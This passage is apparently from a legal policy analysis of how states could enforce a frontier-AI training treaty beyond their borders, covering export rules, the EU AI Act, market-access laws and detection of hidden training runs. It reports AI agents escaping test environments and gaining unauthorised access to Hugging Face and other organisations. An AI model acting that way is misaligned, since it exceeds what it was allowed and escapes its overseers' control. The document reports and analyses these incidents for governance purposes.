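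American law already defines the companies it wants to keep Americans away from much more broadly than the companies it binds. Part 850 treats a company as Chinese if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, has its principal place of business there, or is at least half Chinese-owned. It treats a company as American only if it is incorporated in the United States. A joint venture that an American and a Chinese company own equally is therefore Chinese and has no American parent. The broad test raises few jurisdictional problems because it only limits what US persons may do. Other governments would be much more likely to object to an equally broad definition of an American company.

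### Forbidding support for the run

A state can also forbid its own people to help the foreign company, without regulating the company itself. The US nuclear assistance rule does this, as does section 744.6 of the US export regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Section 744.6 applies to "U.S. persons" wherever they are. According to Learn Export Compliance, an American training website, export law defines them much as Part 850 does but also includes refugees and others with protected status.

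As of August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* sets out two groups of bans, the older of which concerns weapons. Without a licence, no US person may support nuclear explosive devices, missiles or chemical and biological weapons in the places listed, or military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. "Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist these ends, so an engineer can break the rule without using American goods or software.

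The newer group, from October 2022, covers chip-making in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Americans need a licence to ship foreign-made equipment to a factory there that makes advanced chips, to authorise such a shipment, or to service the equipment. This applies if the factory's owner, or the owner's ultimate parent, is headquartered in one of these countries. BIS normally refuses the licence.

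Section 744.6 has no clause on training AI models. An American who joined a Chinese laboratory to train a commercial chatbot would not break it, but one who knew the model was for a military-intelligence agency would need a licence. State A could model a training clause on the chip clause, forbidding its nationals to authorise, operate or maintain a training run above the threshold for any company without a licence from a treaty party.

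Like the nuclear rule, a ban on support cannot stop a subsidiary that needs no help from anyone from A. A duty on the parent would still apply to that subsidiary as long as the parent kept its majority.

Bans on support can disrupt companies that are not their target. When the chip clause took effect in October 2022, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its US staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. BIS has since excluded Americans who work for companies with headquarters in the United States or listed allied countries, unless a parent in an embargoed country owns most of the company. An American freelancer therefore needs no licence to work for a Dutch company but may need one to do the same job for a company elsewhere. Under an AI treaty, a similar exemption could cover employees of companies whose home state had joined and had passed its own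 statute.

### Which employees the law should bind

Section 744.6 covers more kinds of work when the danger is greater. For weapons, knowingly helping in any job is enough. For chips, the rule covers people who authorise shipments, make deliveries or service the items, and excludes clerical work such as arranging shipment or preparing financial documents. Part 850 is narrower still. An American at a foreign company may not "knowingly direct" an investment that would be illegal for an American to make, and this ban covers only officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities. The 2026 proposal would extend the ban to deals that an American may make but must report.

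Part 850 lets such executives protect themselves by recusal, which requires them to stay out of the approval process, the documents and the negotiations. Recusal makes sense for an investment, which a committee approves on a given day, but it would work badly for a training run, because a chief scientist could abstain from the vote and then lead the team for six months. An AI rule would have to count directing the technical work as participation.

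A rule limited to executives would miss engineers whose skills the foreign laboratory could not easily replace, while one that covered everyone would bind recruiters and cleaners. A rule that listed the covered tasks would still leave hard cases, such as the person who prepares the training data.

Part 850 treats a person as knowing a fact if they actually know it, are aware that it is highly probable, or have reason to know it. The last category would matter in a laboratory, where a junior engineer may never see the total computation but could often work it out easily. Scher and colleagues estimate that a month on 1,000 H100 chips is more than enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, so an engineer who knows the size of the cluster and the length of the run has reason to know that it will pass that limit. Engineers who see only one component of the software may not have reason to know this.

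Dual nationals fall under both states' laws. The 1930 Hague Convention on nationality lets each state treat a dual national as its own and bars either from giving the person diplomatic protection against the other. An engineer with the passports of A and B who has lived in B since childhood could therefore commit an offence under A's law by doing ordinary work at home. A could exempt dual nationals who live permanently in B, but the exemption might cover some of the engineers a laboratory in B would most want to hire. Individual licences seem better. Part 850 doesn't exempt dual nationals. Those with US citizenship remain US persons, and for that reason they don't count as Chinese persons in whom Americans may not invest.

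The chemical weapons clause covers only nationals, whereas both American rules also apply to permanent residents abroad. That could matter a good deal in AI, where many researchers work outside their country of citizenship. Residence is a weaker link than nationality, however, especially once the person has left for good. The American rules also bind anyone in the United States, such as a researcher on a temporary visa, but only while they are there.

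### Which duties can travel

An AI statute would probably contain several duties, and some would work better abroad than others. The table covers the case in which A's company trains in B, which has not joined the treaty.

| Duty | What A needs from B | How it would apply to a subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the run | Nothing, unless B's law requires the run | The parent must prevent the run |
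| Licence before training | Nothing for the decision; B's tolerance for checks on site | The parent must not let the run start without a licence |
| Reporting | Laws that let the data leave B | The parent reports what it can obtain |
| Audit by a private firm | Permission for the auditors to work there | The parent arranges it through its votes or by contract |
| Inspection by officials | B's consent | B's consent, as well as the subsidiary's cooperation |

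A ban is the easiest kind of rule for state A to apply to a company's training in state B, because the company can obey it by doing nothing. B's law permits the training run but rarely requires it, so the company breaks neither law by staying away. A's officials need not enter B to enforce the ban, and the evidence of an offence may be in A, in the parent company's contracts, payments and messages.

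A licence requirement is a ban with an exception, and state A can decide at home whether to grant a licence, using documents that the company submits. It is harder for A to check whether the company follows the licence's conditions, such as a limit on the size of the training run or safety tests halfway through, because the computers are in state B.

Reporting requires only information that the company holds. A parent can also collect it from a subsidiary, as was assumed in the Amidi case, provided that B has no secrecy law against sending it. However, Part 850 lets investors report after the deal is done, which would be too late for training. It is also hard to tell how many companies fail to report. The Treasury had received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), but it found the Amidi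 deal through its own monitoring. A training run on rented computers would probably leave fewer public traces than a purchase of shares.

Audits and inspections need people on site. A private auditor can go in with the company's consent, if B lets auditors do the work. An official of A who inspects a data centre is exercising public power on B's territory, so A needs B's consent even if the company agrees. The United States had this problem with accounting firms in China. American law requires a US oversight board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges, including firms abroad, but China refused the inspectors full access for years. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar the Chinese companies those firms audited from American exchanges, and the inspectors got full access only after an agreement with the Chinese authorities in 2022.

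A can avoid part of the problem by making access for inspectors a condition of the licence. Its statute could forbid its companies, and through them their subsidiaries, to train above the threshold in any country that does not admit the treaty's inspectors, following the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for Schedule 1 chemicals. A company could then not train in B until B agreed to let inspectors in, even if A would readily have licensed the same run at home.

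## Must the law also reach foreign developers who serve the domestic market?

A state that cannot forbid a foreign laboratory's training run can still bar the laboratory from selling the resulting model to the state's residents. It can do this with a market-access rule, which binds anyone who supplies a product in the domestic market, wherever they are based. Such a rule suits the case where a company of State B trains a model in B and sells access to users in State A.

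### How a market rule differs from a nationality rule

A nationality rule applies to a country's people and companies wherever they go, while a market-access rule applies to suppliers based on what they sell and to whom. A market-access rule therefore treats a laboratory from country A, its subsidiary in country B and an unrelated company from B alike if all three sell in A. Any of them can escape the rule by leaving A's market.

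A can threaten its own nationals with prison, fines and the loss of assets at home. But a foreign supplier may have no staff or property in A, in which case A can reliably threaten only to cut off access to its customers. That threat is strong if A has a large market and weak if it has a small one, and it has no effect on a company that doesn't want customers there.

A market rule also tends to apply late, because training is over by the time a model goes on sale. To partly solve this, A could forbid anyone to supply a model unless a government had licensed its training run in advance. Developers who planned to sell in A would then have to apply before they started training, but those with no such plans could train first and decide later whether to sell there.

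Legislatures already set conditions on how and where producers outside their territory work. California forbids the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected the pork producers' challenge to that law. The case concerned trade between American states, so the Court did not have to consider the rules that protect foreign suppliers.

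### The European Union's rule

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Placing a system or model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, whether or not anyone pays.

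Article 2 also covers providers and users of AI systems who are outside the Union if people use the system's output in the Union. Suppose a firm in B ranks job applicants with an AI system and emails the ranking to an employer in France. The act covers the firm even though it has sold no software in the Union. But this clause refers only to AI systems, not to the models inside them, so it does not by itself cover the laboratory that trained the underlying model.

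A model trained abroad is not exempt if someone later supplies it in the Union. The act's preamble states this explicitly for copyright, where a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever the training took place. For a company of B that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to sell it in Europe, the main steps are as follows.

1. The company notifies the European Commission. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm, and the company has two weeks to notify once it knows that the model will pass that limit.
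2. It appoints a representative in the Union.
3. It prepares technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Because of the systemic risk, it must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.
4. It puts the model on sale. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, can then demand documents, test the model itself and require changes. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.
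5. If the company breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The company does not need permission to start the training run, because the act gives the Commission no power to license it. The duties in these steps have applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

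### A representative inside the market

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider of a general-purpose AI model from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative in the Union, by written mandate, before it places the model on the market there (text reproduced in RGPD, *Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Union had already used this requirement in its laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices (Friedl 2025).

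The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, the representative must also keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market. It answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

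This gives the AI Office an address in Europe and a file that it can read without B's help. The representative wouldn't pay for the provider's failures, because the fines for model providers fall on the provider. The representative also knows only what the provider tells it, so it would have no way to find out if the provider trained a second model and never mentioned it.

### How the Commission has used its powers

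The European Commission sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

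Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A request must set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for foreign providers, writes that the AI Office now expects these providers to have appointed a representative.

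Two American companies soon became the main test of how far the law extends. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their AI agents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office requested information because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

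These incidents, however, happened during testing, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a system that someone had put into service.

Commission officials have described their authority in different ways:

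- In a statement quoted by Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission said that the duties on advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".
- A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could enforce the act from the testing phase if a provider lost control of a model and this affected the EU's internal market. His statement appears in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*
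- An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the act in the testing phase, but that it could do so once an escaped model affected the EU market.

The first statement is the broadest, and the exclusion for development makes it hard to apply to a model that never goes on sale. It makes more sense as a retrospective duty, since the AI Office can ask how a company managed risks throughout training once the company sells the model in the Union. The other two statements rely on harm in Europe, which is close to effects jurisdiction, but nothing in Article 2's list of covered persons makes a developer subject to the act because its model causes harm.

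The Commission has two better arguments. First, the exclusion for development does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a court might accept that an agent that escaped onto another company's servers was being tested in this sense, even though the developer never planned such a test. Second, if the escaped agent ran on a model that the developer was already selling in Europe, the exclusion would not apply to that model.

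By mid-October the Commission had announced no finding that either company had broken the act. Soares reports one clearer lapse, which the Commission acknowledged. OpenAI had failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission also told AFP that several providers had complied with its requests, without naming them.

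So the act has at least made foreign developers answer questions, but this is weak evidence that it would work on unwilling companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models and would risk losing European customers by refusing. The AI Office, which has around 125 staff, has not yet had to deal with a large foreign developer that refuses to answer.

The EU also gains little leverage from threatening to take a model off its market if Europeans can hardly get the model anyway. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's model Mythos, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad.

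### South Korea, California and New York

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the domestic market or users in South Korea. This is wider than the European wording, because a developer could affect Korean users without selling them anything. A foreign company must appoint a domestic agent if it exceeds any of several size thresholds, including a million daily users in the country. The act's safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, wherever they were trained.

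The Korean law's penalties are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine gives a large foreign developer little reason to comply, though it might do so to protect its reputation or its relations with the government.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition has no requirement about where the person or the computers are. Most of the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

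Read literally, SB 53 would cover a laboratory in B that had never dealt with anyone in California. A court would be unlikely to read it that way, because California's courts presume that a state statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to, and the US Constitution limits a state's power over companies that have no connection with it. The duty that California could most safely apply to a foreign developer, legally, is the duty to publish a safety report when it deploys a new model, at least if it offers the model to Californians.

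New York's legislature was more explicit. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, covered only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Any one of these connections is enough, so the wording covers a model trained in B if the developer offers it in New York, as well as a model trained in New York and sold only abroad. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought its duties closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

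| Law | What connects a developer to the jurisdiction | Does a model trained elsewhere count? | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supplying a model or system there, or use of a system's output there | Yes, if someone supplies it in the EU | 10²⁵ FLOP for the presumption of systemic risk |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An effect on the domestic market or users | Yes | 10²⁶ FLOP for the safety duties |
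| California's SB 53 | Not stated | Yes in the definition, but a court may require a link with California | 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025 text) | Development, deployment or operation of the model in the state | Yes, if the model is deployed or operates in the state | 10²⁶ operations |

All four laws impose duties on developers during or after training, and none makes a foreign training run itself unlawful. A statute implementing a treaty that banned unlicensed runs could borrow these laws' definitions of who is covered, but it would need a new prohibition on supplying the resulting models.

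Few other states have gone even this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions that regulate AI but have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the provisions found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

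There is also a dispute about whether market rules change how developers train their models. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI compliance is divisible, meaning that a company can train one model for the whole world and write extra documents for European customers. On this view, EU rules change the paperwork but not the model. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. The first view is persuasive for transparency duties, but a licence condition on the training run would be different because a company could not comply with it for European customers only.

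### Refusing imports from countries without a certificate

A state can also assess the country where a model was trained instead of each developer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted common safety standards and could enforce them. In the paper's example, the standards would require licences for developing models above 10²⁴ FLOP and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

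Participating states would then refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries could be required to write these restrictions into their own law to keep their certificates. Each state would normally rather leave punishing a defector to others, but if the restrictions are already law in every participating state, they apply unless states organise to stop them.

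The stricter rule would be harder to launch because it needs more political will at the start. It could also collapse if a key state left, since the others might then abandon it one after another.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that fails. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, although they note that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

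Under certification, a company from A that trained a model in uncertified B, directly or through a subsidiary, could not sell it in A. Unlike under nationality rules, A's officials would not have to decide whether the subsidiary is a national of A or whether the parent took reasonable steps. But the company could still train in B for customers elsewhere.

Trade law is the main legal difficulty. The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) limit a state's freedom to treat imports worse because of where they come from. Trager and colleagues argue that exceptions for safety, health and national security would probably permit the restrictions. Under the safety exceptions, a state may have to show that a restriction is necessary. A WTO panel would consider four things:

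- how important the protected interest is,
- how much the measure contributes to it,
- how much the measure restricts trade,
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They expect AI safety to pass the first test easily, and the others if the controls reduce the risk. They acknowledge that the exceptions usually concern the final product, and only arguably how a company made it. This could decide a case, because a model from an unlicensed training run may behave exactly like one from a licensed run.

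In the closest WTO dispute, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and it had refused even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country lacked a certificate. The United States then agreed to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

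An AI certificate would share the shrimp ban's second fault. A careful laboratory in B could follow every standard and still lose its foreign customers because B's government had failed an audit. Trager and colleagues chose to certify countries partly so that each government, rather than an international body, would supervise the companies that hold sensitive technology. To survive a complaint, though, the scheme might need a way for a company in an uncertified country to prove that its own run was safe. Foreign inspectors could check individual companies, but Trager and colleagues, who mention this option, warn that it would be controversial and could make a country's own certificate less valuable.

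No international body certifies countries in this way yet, and later proposals and rules have adopted only parts of the idea. The Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposed uses only the export restrictions. A US rule of January 2025 restricts imports, barring certain connected cars and car software linked to China or Russia. It restricts products by country of origin, as Trager and colleagues suggest, but China and Russia cannot have the ban lifted by meeting a common standard.

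### Models that never leave the company

Some of the most dangerous uses of a model may never involve a customer. A laboratory in B could train a model above the treaty's threshold and use it only for its own research. The summer's testing incidents suggest that such a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells it.

European law covers part of this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the duties also apply to a model used for internal processes if these are essential to a product or service for third parties, or if they affect people's rights in the Union. A developer would probably be covered if it used an unreleased model to run the chatbot it sells in Europe, but probably not if it used the model only to design its next one, at least until something went wrong.

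California's rule is more direct and requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is easier for California than for most places because several of the largest laboratories have their offices there. The same rule in a country with no laboratories would depend entirely on foreign companies' willingness to report.

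A market rule could cover internal models if it applied to the company instead of the product. A's statute could bar a company from selling any model in A unless all of the company's training runs, including those for internal use, were licensed. A company that secretly trained a model in B would then risk losing its sales in A. A's regulator would still have to learn of the secret run, and other governments might object that A was using the sale of one product to police another.

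### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. If a company in B publishes a model's weights online, users in A can download them without buying anything.

In principle the EU act covers models supplied free of charge, because this still counts as placing them on the market. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from some duties, but BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* says a licence limited to non-commercial or research use doesn't qualify. According to GDPRLocal's *Article 54*, exempt developers need not appoint a representative unless the model presents systemic risks. The exemptions therefore do not cover the most powerful models, which are the ones a treaty would regulate.

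Enforcement is much harder when a foreign company releases a model's weights for download than when it hosts the model itself. If the company earns nothing from downloads in country A, it loses nothing when A bans them. A also cannot recall the copies that people have already saved. It can order websites on its territory to remove the weights and forbid businesses there to build products on them. These measures could keep the model out of banks and hospitals, but they would not stop a person in A who wanted to misuse it.

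Certification has the same weakness. A company in a certified country could adapt open weights from B and sell a product without disclosing the weights' origin. The importing state would need a record of where each component came from. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

### Access through an intermediary

Suppose the company in B sells only to a reseller in a third country, C. The reseller builds a chatbot on the model and offers it to users in A. The company in B can truthfully say it has no customers in A.

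CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that under EU law one company may provide a model and another the system built on it, and each has its own duties. According to BCLP, a business that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, whoever builds the model into a system and sells it there counts as the model's provider.

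Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models already withholds rights to the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies based there, although they may use products that others build on those models.

The guideline prevents a developer from supplying Europe through a reseller while nobody is responsible for the model. But the reseller may know little about the training, and it cannot test or document a run that finished a year earlier in another country. An honest reseller will have to obtain the records from the developer or stay out of the market. For an AI treaty, a ban on supplying any model from an unlicensed run would be simpler to apply to resellers than a list of required documents, because a reseller would only have to check whether a licence existed.

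### A company that sells nothing in A

A market rule does not reach a company of State B that trains in State B and has no direct or indirect customers in State A. State A has no sale to forbid, and the company has no reason to appoint a representative there.

If the model escaped and damaged computers in A, A could claim jurisdiction over the harm. A Commission official took this view of the Hugging Face incident, and Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. But A could make this claim only after the damage, and a company with no business in A has little to lose by ignoring it.

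Certification would put pressure on B's government. If other states refused B's AI products and stopped selling it chips, the government would have a reason to regulate the laboratory, even though it exports nothing. This might work if B had other AI companies that needed foreign customers. Certification would do little if B had set up the laboratory for its own strategic purposes and already had the chips it needed.

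### Should the treaty require market rules?

The first argument for a mandatory rule is competition. If the treaty covered only each party's territory and nationals, laboratories in party A would need licences, while a rival in non-party B could train without one and sell to the same customers in A. A's companies would lose business because A had complied, and they would have a good argument for A to leave the treaty. An optional rule would not fully solve this, because the rival could still sell in the parties that had not adopted it.

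The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It requires parties to ban imports of the listed chemicals from states outside the treaty, except those that can show they comply with its limits. Every UN member has now joined, partly because of this rule. But in 1993 the parties decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with them. A ban on every product designed with the help of an unlicensed AI model would run into the same problem.

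A treaty duty would also help a state defend its law under trade rules. WTO rules on technical standards favour measures based on international standards, and a state can answer a charge of protectionism more easily if it applies a common international rule to its own companies and to foreigners than if it applies a rule it wrote itself.

One reason to leave the matter to each state is that many states lack the capacity to enforce such a law. Schwab and colleagues describe the position of a country that must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". They also found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI in such countries had the power to act on the results. Many of these countries could copy a European-style law but could not enforce it. Some parliaments have been slow to pass even a short criminal provision for the chemical weapons treaty, and a system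 of documents, tests and representatives would require far more work.

A developer may also find it cheaper to leave a small country than to comply with its rules, in which case the country would lose a useful product and gain little safety. Governments that depend on foreign AI may refuse to sign a treaty that obliges them to take that risk. The United States might object too, since most companies that the EU regulates under its AI Act are American and, as AFP notes, President Trump firmly opposes regulation of the sector.

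These objections, though strong against a duty to copy the European system, are much weaker against a single prohibition. The treaty could require every party to forbid the supply of models from unlicensed runs above the threshold, and to accept other parties' licences. A country with no AI regulator could consult a shared list of licensed models and order payment companies, app stores and cloud providers on its territory not to deal with any model that needed a licence and was not listed. Each state would still set its own rules on fines, representatives and tests. A developer could evade the prohibition by understating the size of its run, because outsiders can estimate only roughly how much computation went into a finished model.

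## Can a state enforce its AI law against conduct abroad?

A state's police cannot act in another country without that country's consent, so a state has to enforce its AI law using the people, assets and evidence it can reach at home and in states that cooperate. Suppose a company from State A rents a data centre in State B, which has not joined the treaty, and trains a model there above the threshold without a licence. A's regulator must detect the run, prove it happened, get hold of the company's people or money, win a case and collect the penalty. B can refuse to help with any of these steps, but A doesn't always need B's help.

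### Detecting the run

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre can be before the usual detection methods miss it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. The paper cites a program that searched satellite images for data centres and found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of those below.

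This matters more if the treaty's threshold is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a company could break the limit in the MIRI draft in a building that satellites would probably miss. At the same rate, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,000 chips more than three years and 10,000 chips about four months. A treaty with the higher threshold would mostly concern facilities visible from space. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Spreading training over many smaller sites would also make inspection harder, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

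B cannot stop satellites, but it can close its airspace to surveillance aircraft and withhold its utilities' electricity records. An image of a data centre does not show who is renting the computers or what they are doing with them. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine.

Chip sales records are another source of information. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of them from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that companies have declared. This would be difficult but not hopeless. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, although it had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total. But a company that rents computers buys no chips, so it would not appear in these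 records.

State A has an advantage when the suspect is its own company, because the company leaves evidence in A. It pays the data centre from a bank account there, sends staff to state B and discusses the project at head office. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists whistleblowers, interviews and unintentional leaks among the ways to find secret AI projects. State A can protect and reward a whistleblower at the company's offices in A, but it can do much less for an employee of an unrelated laboratory in B.

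### Obtaining evidence

The formal way to get evidence from another country is mutual legal assistance, in which A's prosecutors ask B's authorities to collect documents or question witnesses. Without a treaty, B has no duty to answer. Even with one, B can often refuse because its own law does not make unlicensed training a crime. Requests are slow even between friendly states. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one.

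A can avoid the request if a company under its authority already holds the records. A court in A can order the parent company to produce its contracts, invoices and internal messages. Cloud providers based in A may be another source of records. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must hand over data they control even if the servers are in another country.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) found that cloud providers already keep much of the information a prosecutor would need. Their billing records show which hardware a customer used and for how many hours, and are hard for the customer to falsify. A bill for 288,000 H100-hours (1,000 chips for 12 days) would show that the customer had enough computing power to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. Providers normally cannot see the customer's code or data, but power consumption and traffic between machines help distinguish a large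 training run from other work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Each computing provider can also monitor only its own machines, so its records are incomplete if a company splits a training run among several providers or uses its own computers.

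If the provider belongs to B, A is back to asking B for help, and B may order the provider not to cooperate.

### Getting hold of a person or a company's assets

If the suspect is a person in B, A can request extradition, but B will normally refuse because the act was lawful there. The suspect then risks arrest only if he travels. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, when she changed planes in Vancouver. The United States wanted to try her for misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Canada had no equivalent sanctions, but in 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the conduct would also count as fraud in Canada, so the extradition case could continue. The case ended in September 2021, when American prosecutors agreed to defer the charges. An engineer wanted for an unlicensed run would be at less risk of extradition from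 State C, unless C had its own law against such runs.

Many states do not extradite their own citizens. Germany's constitution forbids it, except to other EU members and international courts. China and Russia also refuse, and Brazil makes exceptions only for naturalised citizens. These countries have traditionally held that a state owes its citizens a trial in its own courts. Britain and the United States generally extradite their citizens, which is one reason common law countries have had less need to prosecute their own citizens for acts abroad.

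When states refuse to extradite their own nationals, nationality jurisdiction is necessary even among states that have joined the treaty. Suppose an engineer from A joins an unlicensed run in C, which has banned such runs, and flies home before the police arrive. C asks for her extradition, and A refuses because she is its citizen. If A's statute applies only on A's territory, A cannot try her either. If it covers nationals abroad, A can prosecute her itself. This is why the cybercrime treaties require a state that refuses to extradite its national to have jurisdiction over the offence. If the run is instead in B, which will neither prosecute nor extradite her, A's law is the only one that could apply to her.

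A state cannot extradite a company, but a company's property is easier to find than a fugitive. Courts in A can freeze the parent's bank accounts and seize its buildings, and the government can suspend other licences the parent needs, such as permits to export chips to its data centres abroad. None of this requires B's cooperation if the parent has enough assets in A.

### Trial and fine

Some countries, including France and Italy, allow trials without the accused, but an American federal court normally cannot start one. Companies appear through their lawyers. Until 2016, a foreign company could sometimes delay an American prosecution because it had no American address where prosecutors could deliver the summons. The federal rules now allow delivery abroad, but a company with nothing in the United States may still ignore the case.

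Collecting the fine is then the main difficulty. As Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." States can agree to enforce each other's fines, as EU members do, but B would have no reason to.

Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition searches, shows how a foreign developer can leave a penalty unpaid. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French authority imposed a further €5.2 million because Clearview had not obeyed its first decision. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that EU law does not apply to it. It does not appear to have paid any of these fines.

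Cutting off supplies can work where a fine does not. In April 2018, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. Within a month, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It then agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, and the department lifted the ban. China's government could not replace the American chips. A laboratory in B that depends on chips from A's suppliers would be similarly vulnerable, though it could keep using the chips it already had.

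### How often states punish bribery abroad

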